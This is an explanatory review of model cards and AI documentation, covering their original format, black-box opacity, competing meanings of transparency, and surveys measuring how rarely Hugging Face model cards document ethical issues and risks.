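# Do model cards record ethical issues, risk mitigation and decision reasoning for black-box AI systems?

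## What a model card is and what makes a system a black box

A model card is a short structured document that developers publish with a machine-learning model. It covers what the model is for, how well it performs and for whom, where it fails, and what ethical issues its use raises. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which later papers usually date to 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January. Developers now attach model cards to models on public sharing platforms, and large AI companies publish similar but longer documents with their main products.

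A black-box system is one whose path from input to output an outsider cannot follow. Doubtful readers can inspect open, readable software themselves, but for a black box the model card may be all they have. How much the card records about ethical issues, steps to reduce risk and the reasoning behind decisions therefore matters most for these systems.

Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to request model, system or data cards whenever they buy a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. He gave this instruction in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum he issued as director of the US Office of Management and Budget. He noted that these cards often include the risks the developer identified and the mitigations it applied, but that remark does not require them to. He also told agencies to avoid, where practicable,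 requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An agency that follows both instructions therefore judges a vendor's risk management largely from the vendor's documents.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted policymakers to learn from a model card how a system may fail in ways that affect people, and they hoped that the affected people could use it to pursue remedies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of the difficulty such people face. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. If the people filling in the survey mistype one percent of them, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. A prisoner could serve extra years because of a typo, and would find it hard to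 contest the error without seeing the calculation.

### The original proposal

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in response to failures that users had discovered only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A model card, one or two pages long, was meant to record such errors before release.

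A model card has nine sections. Model Details gives the developer, date, version, model type, license and a contact address. Intended Use covers the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope. Factors lists whatever might affect performance, such as groups of people, the camera or microphone, and the lighting. Metrics lists the performance measures and decision thresholds. Evaluation Data and Training Data describe the datasets. Quantitative Analyses gives the results, which the developer should break down by single factors and by combinations of them, so that the averages for men and for older people do not hide a high error rate for older men. The eighth section is Ethical Considerations, and the ninth is Caveats and Recommendations.

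In the original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues did not want the Model Details section to force developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also accepted that a developer might be unable to describe the training data in full. In that case, they asked for the basic distribution of groups in the data and anything else that hints at biases the model may have learned.

For Ethical Considerations they suggested five questions:

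- Does the model use sensitive data, such as data on legally protected groups?
- Is it meant to inform decisions about matters central to human life, such as health or safety, or could someone use it that way?
- What did the developers do during development to mitigate risks?
- What harms might follow from use, to whom, how likely and how large?
- Which known uses are especially fraught?

If developers could not determine the harms, they were to write that they had considered them but that they remained unknown. The section could also mention review by an external board or testing with a particular community. The Caveats and Recommendations section covered any remaining points: further tests that the results showed were needed, groups missing from the evaluation data, and advice on use.

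The reasoning behind decisions has no section of its own, but developers should explain elsewhere in the card why they chose their metrics, thresholds and test data. These explanations all concern design rationale, meaning why the developers built, limited or released the model as they did. Case explanations, which account for one particular output, appear only among the optional extras, where Mitchell and colleagues mention techniques such as saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of an image a model responded to).

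Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, suspect that the format is partly responsible for the thin ethical content in published cards, because the proposal introduced ethical considerations as a vague concept at the end of the document. The proposal's five questions are fairly concrete, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) condenses them into a usable instruction to give the foreseen risks and how the developers mitigated them. But the criticism is fair when applied to the presentation. In the format's one-page summary, the part a busy developer would copy, the last two sections are bare headings, while every other section has prompts or guidance.

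The first of the paper's two example cards, for a neural network that detects smiles in photographs, shows the effect. Most of the card is good. It lists cartoon effects and help for blind people among the intended uses, and it rules out emotion detection because annotators labeled how faces looked, not what people felt. It reports four kinds of error by age and gender, with 95 percent confidence intervals. One chart shows that the model is wrong much more often when it labels older men as smiling than when it labels people in other groups as smiling.

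The Ethical Considerations section has two short sentences, stating that the faces belong to celebrities and that nobody inferred or annotated new information. These more or less answer the question about data, but not the other four. The caveats are more informative. They disclose that the evaluation does not cover race or skin type, which other researchers had linked to disproportionate errors, and that it treats gender as binary. To address the result for older men, Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on pictures of older men, but this advice is in the text of the paper, and the card has only the bar on the chart.

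### Related documents

People confuse model cards with several other documents that serve similar purposes. One is the datasheet, which describes a dataset rather than a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the electronics industry and grouped its questions by stage, from the motive for collecting the data to its maintenance.

An IBM FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may combine many models. A speech translation service, for instance, needs one model to recognize the words and another to translate them. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) argued that a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe, so documenting the parts is not enough. They modeled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a statement in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product.

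Most developers encounter model cards as README files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists their conventional sections as Training, Evaluation, Uses, Limitations, Environmental Impact, Citation and How to Start. The list no longer includes Ethical Considerations, so any remaining ethical content has to go under Limitations or Uses.

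A system card is the longer report that an AI company publishes with a major model or product. It mostly covers safety tests and safeguards, and can describe the filters and instructions around a model as well as the model itself.

### Two kinds of black box

According to Rudin, a black box can be a model that is too complicated for any human to understand, or a proprietary one that only its owner may inspect. Some models are both. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper about opacity in astronomy, presents this distinction alongside an earlier one by Burrell (2016), who counted technical illiteracy as a source of opacity in addition to complexity and secrecy. Plain writing helps with illiteracy, but complexity and secrecy need more thought.

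Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is complicated but not secret. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the weights, training data, code, intermediate versions and training logs. But the larger model has 32 billion parameters, which its makers first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and full access to all of this does not explain why it gave a particular answer. Ettinger and colleagues write that people can trace the model's reasoning back to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool for earlier Olmo models that finds long, unusual strings of words in an answer that also occur verbatim in the training data, and displays the source documents within seconds, but they warn against reading those documents as causes of the answer.

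The large companies are no better placed to understand their own models. Anthropic's interpretability researchers admit on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where they post their work, that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

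COMPAS, by contrast, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand rather than with a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it. The secrecy may affect how judges use the score. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, but Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. A document given to judges could tell them in one sentence.

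Mitchell and colleagues' second example card covers Perspective API's toxicity classifier, which scores how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. The classifier is opaque in both ways, because it is a neural network and its training data are proprietary. The card still records that the training comments came from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, that crowdworkers labeled them, and that "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its ethics section names five values and explains that the classifier ignores a user's history to protect privacy. Test results for two versions show that the first performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that the fifth performed far more evenly. But the card leaves out how the developers achieved this; the Perspective team describes its bias mitigation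 techniques in a separate publication.

A document can, in principle, fully remedy secrecy, because the owner of a secret system already has the missing facts and could write them down. Whether the owner should have to is a question about commercial interests and law. But a model card can't record the path by which a large neural network reached a particular output, because the network is so complex that even its developers don't know that path.

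Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think people overstate this second obstacle. They distinguish deliberate from technical opacity and argue that much of the information needed for accountability is available in both cases. A developer can report how often a system makes errors, whom those errors disadvantage, what objective the system pursues, and what sort of data went into it, without understanding its inner workings. They add that reporting error rates doesn't reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. They also point out that someone chose the opaque model, often for a small gain in performance, and the reasons for such a choice can be written down briefly.

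Rudin would not accept good documentation as a substitute for a model people can read, at least where liberty or health is at stake. In data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offenses predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS did. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data like this and does not carry over easily to language models, which have no readable equivalent. She also proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable method would have been, and a model card would be a suitable place to report it.

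### Four tests for a passage in a card

A model card could contain all of this. We need four tests to judge what an actual card contains, and the later ones are harder to pass.

Surveys of many thousands of model cards can only check by machine whether a section is present, and automated checks are easy to pass. Liang and colleagues detected sections by keyword, so a mention of CO2 indicated a section on environmental impact. About 85 percent of the sections they found this way were text that model-building software had apparently inserted automatically. A section can also have a heading but no real content. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) describes how Hugging Face filled its template for dataset cards with the placeholder "More Information Needed," hoping that somebody would eventually replace it.

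Model cards differ in how specific their warnings are. Liang and colleagues quote a card whose developer warns that the model may have the same biases as the older model it is built on. The reader has to guess what those biases are and whom they affect. The smile detector's caveat about race and skin type is no longer, but it identifies the gap in the testing.

One test of a model card entry is whether a reader can act on it. As an example of an out-of-scope use, Mitchell and colleagues suggest stating that a text classifier is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens. A programmer can easily build that limit into a product. Other warnings may be specific and still give the reader nothing to do. McMillan-Major and colleagues also worry about developers who document a known harm to justify the work, without trying to fix it.

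*Could an outsider check the contents?* Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card is only as accurate as its creator is honest, and they recommended third-party audits alongside it. Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. In Arnold and colleagues' scheme, suppliers run their own tests, but the scheme's designers wanted standard metrics precise enough for customers to reproduce the results, so that suppliers could not pick flattering conditions. The toxicity card's test sentences are open source, so an outsider with access to the classifier could run them and compare the scores, but would have to take the description of the training comments on trust.

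## What transparency means in technical documentation and why it stays vague

People who ask for more transparency about Perspective's toxicity classifier could want different things. A journalist might want to know what share of the training comments came from each forum, a programmer might want to download the classifier, and a commenter whose post scored as toxic might want to know why. All three would call this transparency, and the developers could fully satisfy one of them while refusing the others.

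In writing about AI, at least five things go by the name of transparency:

- disclosure, when a developer states facts about a model, such as its error rates or the sources of its training data (a model card is a kind of disclosure);
- openness, when the public can download the weights, the code or the data;
- interpretability, when a person can follow how the model turns an input into an output;
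- case explanation, when someone or something accounts for one particular output;
- audit access, when outsiders may test the system or inspect its records, whether or not they publish what they find.

### One kind of transparency without another

AI companies that let the public download their models do not necessarily disclose more about them than companies that keep their models closed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30 points, although anyone can download the models that were assessed. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, finished in the top three, although its customers cannot download its model and their software can only send it queries through an API.

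Downloadable weights allow some auditing because anyone can run tests on the model, and an API also allows some testing. But neither lets an outsider check a statement about the training data. The Index has a separate question on whether any third party has direct access to that data.

Sometimes there are good reasons to give people access to data without making it public. The Sovereign Bodies Institute keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute, out of respect for the families, publishes only a data dictionary and reviews each request for anything more.

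A model card can be complete and accurate and still fail to show a fault that would be visible in a readable model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the data because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have received less treatment. A card with accuracy figures, even broken down by asthma, would not have revealed this problem.

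This poses a problem for Cofone and Strandburg's view that developers can supply much of what is needed for accountability without understanding a model's inner workings. But their list includes the objective and the data, and a one-sentence note that the model predicts deaths under the treatment patients already get might have warned a careful doctor.

Explanations of individual cases are another form of transparency. A prisoner could find the error rates for people like him in a full model card for COMPAS, but he could not learn from it that his own survey contained a typo.

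### Interpretability is also several things

Lipton noticed that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He divided what they meant into accounts of how a model works, which he calls transparency, and explanations produced after the model has given its output.

A model can be transparent at three levels. The whole model is transparent if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning; for example, a decision tree node might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The training algorithm is transparent if mathematicians can prove how training will behave, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

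Lipton questions the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He thinks it is clearly right only about the training algorithm. Nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, and a compact neural network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. Single weights can also mislead, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. By these standards, Rudin's three rules for predicting re-arrest are clear at every level that matters to a defendant, while COMPAS, which has far more inputs, might at best be clear part by part.

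People affected by a decision usually get an explanation after the fact, if at all, and Lipton is wary of these explanations. He describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its output could sound plausible without describing why the first model acted as it did. Saliency maps hold only for the exact input, and moving one pixel may produce a very different map. Lipton compares misleading explanations to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

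He was writing before chatbots, about models that classify and predict, but the problem remains. The Index gives a point to companies that let users see intermediate tokens, the text a model generates before its answer. None of its 100 questions is about whether that text reflects how the model reached the answer.

Lipton advises anyone who claims a model is interpretable to pick a definition and show that the model meets it. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, he thinks the explanation must contain claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are false.

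### Whether seeing is enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford doubt that anyone can govern a system just by seeing inside it, and they list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Several apply directly to documents. An organization can hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones, such as by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure changes little when a company can ignore public shame, as data brokers have. It also leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and work out what to do about it. If a system keeps learning, a document describes it only as it was at one point in time.

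One of their examples is Google's Photos app, which tagged Black people as gorillas. The engineers had full access to the system's design and still could not say precisely where the problem arose. Audit access alone would have shown an outsider that the problem existed, but little else.

Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system rather than into it, examining the people, institutions and practices around the code. Hardcastle, Henne and colleagues describe a similar shift among sociologists, from treating transparency as a technical fix to studying the social, political and environmental relations around AI. This is good advice for an investigator but less useful to a developer filling in a model card, because it is hard to say where a system's surroundings end.

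The argument does refute the claim that publishing information is sufficient for accountability, but few people who design documentation formats still claim this. Chmielinski and colleagues, who include the lead author of the original model card proposal, call documentation necessary but not sufficient. The objection leaves open who should examine the published information. *Transparent to whom?*, an article on algorithmic accountability, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.

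### Why the word stays vague

Transparency stays vague partly because readers need different things from documentation. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) distinguishes two groups of readers. Companies and users who build on a system need to know how it works and what risks it carries, while policymakers and researchers want to hold the developer responsible for harm. Chmielinski and colleagues divide readers more finely, noting that a data scientist may look for performance metrics, a compliance officer for the license and the origin of the data, and an affected consumer for bias.

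Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to decide who will read a report and what those readers have to decide before choosing what to put in it. Investors allocate capital, governments write and enforce rules, civil society organizations campaign, and AI researchers plan safety work. One report won't serve them all, partly because some want to know about the model, some about the whole system and some about the corporation.

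The proposed reports would contain information that is material, a concept borrowed from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. Benchmark results may therefore be material to a customer but matter very little to an investor. The reports would also appear on a regular schedule in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies and years.

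Both men have spent decades on sustainability reporting, and they have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and it is one of Allison-Hope's clients. Their argument is still sound as far as it goes, and following it would improve many documents that seem to be written for no particular reader. Its weak point is the phrase "primary users." A defendant whom COMPAS scores is not a user of COMPAS and has no purchase or investment to decide on. If a company may choose its audience, it can leave out the people with the most reason to complain and still meet the standard.

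The term also covers transparency both as a means and as an end. Chmielinski and colleagues explicitly value it as a means to other things, such as accountability, fair treatment and reproducible results, so it makes sense to ask whether a document achieved any of them. But if transparency is valued for its own sake, publishing the document already counts as success.

Definitions also mix the different senses of transparency. ITI, a trade association of technology companies, wrote that accountability in the context of transparency means making users aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including, where appropriate, explaining and justifying a particular decision. A company can tell users they are interacting with AI in a line of on-screen text, but nobody may be able to reliably explain and justify a large neural network's decision.

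Researchers are no more consistent in how they define transparency, and a developer could satisfy any one of the following three definitions while failing the other two. Lipton applies the term to the model's mechanism and puts after-the-fact explanations in a separate category. Puhlfürß and colleagues include explanations of outputs under transparency and place audits under reliability. For Chmielinski and colleagues, transparency largely means documenting how people built, tested and deployed a system.

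The original model card template contributed to the vagueness by leaving the ethics section so open. Some competing formats for documenting datasets ask more explicit ethical questions. Developers also choose their own headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. To compare how two developers handled the same risk, a reader must first find out what each of them called it.

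Finally, a loose definition of transparency suits companies. If any published document counts, a company can call itself transparent without disclosing anything that might embarrass it. There is little direct evidence that companies keep the term vague for this reason, though Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools. Some of the companies that declined to take part in the Index gave reasons that would have been harder to defend under a settled definition. One did not regard itself as an AI developer. Another told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers that year all sold to businesses.

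### What model cards overlook

Puhlfürß and colleagues tried to measure how much of the ethical content in AI guidelines is missing from documentation in practice. They read 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks (the original model card proposal, IBM's FactSheets and a format for describing explanation methods), three quantitative studies of model cards and ten actual cards. From these sources they drew up 43 requirements, nearly all of them instructions to explain or provide something, and recorded which sources mention each one.

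| Source | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| IBM FactSheets | 24 |
| Original model card proposal | 20 |
| Five cards that earlier studies had praised | 13 |
| Five cards for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025 | 11 |

In the figures for the cards, a requirement counts as covered if any one of the five mentions it, so a single card usually covers fewer requirements than the total.

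All ten cards report on the quality of the training or evaluation, and almost all give intended uses. None covers explainability, meaning how people can get an explanation of the model's output and whom that explanation suits, although 21 of the 26 guidelines ask for it. Puhlfürß and colleagues find that the original proposal omits it too, so a developer could fill in every section and still leave explainability out.

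The cards also don't cover user autonomy, such as whether a human can override the model's predictions. They never discuss trade-offs between competing goals like accuracy and fairness, although the guidelines often raise these trade-offs. They note that a model may be biased but give no details of how the developers looked for bias or reduced it.

Ten cards is a small sample, and one researcher did most of the work in each round of the analysis. Some requirements also don't suit a bare model. For instance, whoever builds a chatbot is usually responsible for telling people that they are talking to an AI. The coding is also debatable in places. Puhlfürß and colleagues found no framework that covers where, how and when developers obtained and processed the training data, yet the toxicity card in the original proposal names some of the forums its comments came from. Still, these limitations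 don't justify leaving out trade-offs or the search for bias, since any developer who made a trade-off or ran a bias test could describe it in a paragraph.

### Making a vague demand testable

Wan and colleagues call transparency a nebulous concept, so the Index replaces it with a list of questions. Each question has a name, a short definition, an example of a good answer and, most importantly, notes on what would satisfy it.

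In the first two editions, a company earned the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities," so vague descriptions could score. Wan and colleagues decided that telling people a language model is capable of "text generation" was useless. For the 2025 edition, they required a list of the capabilities the company specifically optimized for during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data, when developers shape how it behaves.

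The new question is better because it is about what the developers did, so a list that left out a major target would be wrong. The list also lets a hospital or school see whether anybody worked on the task it has in mind. Outsiders still can't check the list without access to the company's records, but a former employee or a regulator could contradict it, which isn't possible with an answer as vague as "text generation."

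The same edition tightened other questions. To claim that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation, a company now has to publish the code and the prompts. Another question asks how the company's mitigations correspond to the risks it has listed, so a reader can run down the list of risks and find any without a mitigation. (The average score fell from 58 to about 40 that year, but the set of companies and most of the questions changed too, so stricter wording may explain only part of the drop.)

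Templates could handle the ethics section the same way. Developers who are asked to describe any ethical considerations can answer with two sentences about celebrities, as in the smile detector's card. Such a thin answer would be harder to give if they were asked which groups the evaluation left out and what error rate they had considered too high for release.

### The case for a flexible definition

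Chmielinski and colleagues defend flexibility because no single approach to documentation fits every system. Their framework is named after four principles: documents should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust (kept up to date). They admit that these principles conflict. A standard format makes comparison easier but leaves less room for details specific to one system. Dataset Nutrition Labels, modeled on food labels, use the same questions for every dataset, even when some are irrelevant. FactSheets let owners write their own questions, which makes the results hard to compare.

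What the documentation should report also depends on how the system is used. For software that looks for cancer in radiology images, the main figure should probably be sensitivity, the share of real cancers it catches, because missing a cancer is so dangerous. For a spam filter, overall accuracy may be enough, since losing a legitimate email can be as bad as letting spam through. A rule that made both developers report the same figure would serve one group of readers badly.

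There is a similar tradeoff between legibility and detail. Meta's system cards for products such as the Instagram feed are easy to follow, but they omit the architecture and training steps that technical readers need. A complete datasheet is detailed but hard for a lay reader to follow. Chmielinski and colleagues suggest writing separate versions for different audiences, or a layered document with a summary at the top.

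Developers also have reasons to withhold some details. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its scores with a simple statistical method and cites interpretability as a reason. Lipton points out that borrowers who know the factors can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. As Cofone and Strandburg noted, disclosing error rates carries no such risk, so it makes little sense to argue for or against "transparency" about a credit score as a whole.

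These are good arguments for letting the contents vary between a cancer detector and a spam filter, but much weaker ones for letting each developer decide what counts as an answer. Chmielinski and colleagues want a base set of information for every system, including its intended use, and they think documentation should be mandatory. A strict list can also make allowances. Under the Index, a company has to disclose only the five largest sources of each kind of data. If it lacks a figure because its cloud provider holds it, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

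Strict questions also have drawbacks. Companies that prepare their own reports and engage more with the Index team score considerably higher, so a score partly measures effort spent on the Index. Yes-or-no scoring also penalizes a trivial omission as much as a serious one. Still, I think the objection that a loose definition lets empty disclosures count is stronger, because even the Index's first two editions gave points for disclosures that its makers later judged useless.

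Flexibility is hardest to police when it covers trade secrets. Chmielinski and colleagues would let owners redact them, and expect regulation to settle what owners may hide. Until it does, a template could at least require developers to mark each redaction and give the reason, so that readers can tell whether information is missing because it is secret or because nobody asked for it.

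## How often developers document ethical issues and risks

Trade secrecy explains little of what is missing from the model cards on Hugging Face. Anyone can download most of the models there, and a warning that a model may be biased reveals no trade secrets. If a card has no such warning, the developers most likely never wrote one, rather than withholding it.

Estimates of how often developers write about ethical issues and risks range from 0.3 to 75 percent, mostly because researchers counted different things and chose different models. When researchers discard empty templates, they find substantive information about risk in about 2 percent of all cards. Among the most popular models, roughly 40 percent of cards have a section on limitations.

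### Section titles and keywords

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest figure, with Ethical Considerations and Caveats and Recommendations sections each appearing in 0.3 percent of the model cards sampled. On July 4, 2022, Hugging Face had 55,280 models, and 39.62 percent had a card with any text in it. Two of the researchers took a random sample of 378 cards and matched each section to the nine in the original model card proposal, adding categories for sections that didn't fit. Nearly all the cards had a section on model details, and about half had one on intended use.

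In a sample of 378 cards, 0.3 percent is one card. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, which is still very low. One card with neither section is for a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president.

But developers can write about ethics under another heading, and with the usual sections on Hugging Face they have little choice. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 popular cards in full in April 2025 for *AI Model Cards*. Only 13 had a section called "ethical considerations" or something similar. Most developers who dealt with ethical matters split them into separate sections on privacy, safety, risks or misuse, which a count of ethics headings would miss.

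Keyword searches find more documentation of ethical issues and risks than the count of titles did. In October 2022, three months after that count, Liang and colleagues searched the headings and text of 32,111 cards and found a limitations section in 17.4 percent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 18 percent gave information on bias, and another study in which fewer than 10 percent gave ethical information.

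Percentages like these depend heavily on which models are counted. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 17.4 percent of 32,111 cards, or about 5,590 cards. Hugging Face had 74,970 model repositories at the time (a repository is the page that holds a model's files), and most had no card, so only 7.5 percent of all the models had a limitations section. They write that 44.2 percent of the repositories had cards, but their counts give 42.8 percent, a figure they also use in a caption.

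After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues also estimated that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by 0.28 percentage points a week, while sections on training were becoming more common.

### Templates and copied text

A keyword search of model cards cannot distinguish a developer's warning from template text that was never filled in. Hugging Face's template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, and some model-building software creates a card from the template automatically. The template includes the sentence that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model." A search for "risks", "biases" or "limitations" would match that sentence, although it contains no information about any particular model.

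For *RiskRAG*, a 2025 paper about a tool for drafting risk reports, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded 461,181 model cards from 765,973 repositories in July 2024. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse, safety and similar topics, and found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14 percent. In 96 percent of those cards, the text was identical to the text in another card. There were only 2,672 distinct versions.

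Most of this apparent copying is template text that developers never replaced. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a second paper by Rao and a partly different team, reported that 52,983 of the 64,116 cards had kept the default text asking for details of the risks. Including some others that mostly pointed to another card, 54,448 contained nothing substantive about risks. That leaves 9,668 cards with substantive content, or 2.1 percent of all those downloaded.

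The rest did include copied text. Only 2,672 different versions existed in total, so at least about 7,000 of the 9,668 cards must repeat another card's text. Some of this copying is reasonable. A developer who retrains someone else's model on new data may keep the original warnings because the old faults are probably still there, but the copied text can't cover any faults that the retraining introduced.

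A separate count from a month earlier came to nearly the same result. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face on June 15, 2024. They kept the 456,545 models that looked ready to use, for instance because the page named a task or offered code for running the model. They then ran Hugging Face's scanner, which checks whether a card's sections are filled in, and removed stock phrases they collected from templates.

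About 15.9 percent of the models had some evaluation, 2.2 percent had text on risks and limitations, and 0.7 percent reported the carbon emissions of training. Around 0.1 percent had all three. The 2.2 percent comes to roughly 10,000 models, very close to the 9,668 cards in the *Catalog*. One count comes from a set of cards and the other from a set of usable models with or without cards, but the two sets are almost the same size. Two teams with different methods therefore agree that in mid-2024 about 10,000 models on Hugging Face had risk documentation that somebody had written or at least chosen to copy.

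Liang's figure would probably also shrink if duplicates were removed. Rao and colleagues ran their own search on the cards Liang had collected and found risk-related sections in 5,546 of them, or 17.3 percent, almost the same share Liang found. But 95 percent of these sections were exact duplicates, and only 322 cards had unique text.

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17.3 to 14 percent, based on the same search of both snapshots. The share of repositories with one rose from 7.4 to 8.4 percent because more repositories had cards. Both shares include blank forms, so neither is a good measure of whether documentation improved. The number of distinct risk texts grew about eightfold, more slowly than the number of cards, which grew fourteenfold.

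*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) is the newest large count. It covers the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2,942,466. The researchers used a program that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model's data, license, limits and other details. Every inventory had the required basic fields but little or nothing on limitations and responsible use. Some of these gaps may come from the program, which could overlook text that a card contains.

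### The most popular models

At the other extreme, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that most cards had what it calls safety-specific fields. It examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 of the 500 (75.2 percent) had these fields. Only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, a developer's rules on how its model may be used.

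The 75.2 percent appears to rest on a search for very broad keywords. Chae and colleagues drew up keyword lists for twelve kinds of risk, based on a risk profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes "weapon" and "nuclear," but also every word that begins with "danger" or "capabilit." By this measure, the documentation for 256 of the 500 models touches on such weapons, but a card would count even if it only advertised the model's reasoning capabilities.

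Other keyword lists have the same fault. The list for information security, the most common category with 288 models, also includes "capabilities," along with "availability" and "integrity." Any word beginning with "environment" counts toward environmental impact, so instructions for setting up a programming environment would match. The list for harmful bias, which matched 183 models (37 percent), has fewer everyday words, although "bias" is also the term for a parameter in a neural network.

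Chae and colleagues complain that developers bury safety information in general text and rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content," without saying what they tested or when the safeguards fail. The 75.2 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of popular models that have any safety documentation, and the gap between it and the 2 percent is not good evidence of rapid improvement.

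Reading the cards gives a lower and more reliable figure. Mehraj and colleagues found that 38 of their 90 popular cards (42 percent) covered limitations, 34 covered risk factors, including possible misuse, and 22 covered potential bias. Five cards from Hugging Face were practically empty, although their models were among the platform's most downloaded or most liked.

The 42 percent is close to the 39 percent that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, when they counted how many of the 100 most downloaded models had a limitations section. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck, since 40 of the 90 cards came from other platforms. Mamirov and colleagues report that about 65 percent of their 100 Hugging Face cards covered safety evaluation and about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, but that developers often treated both superficially.

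| Count | Date | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 378 random cards | A section classed as Ethical Considerations | 0.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Limitations keywords in headings or text | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 100 most downloaded | The same | 39% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | Risk text, with template phrases removed | 2.2% |
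| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | Any risk-related section | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | The same cards | A risk-related section with substance | 2.1% |
| Mehraj and colleagues | April 2025 | 90 popular cards | Limitations, found by reading | 42% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

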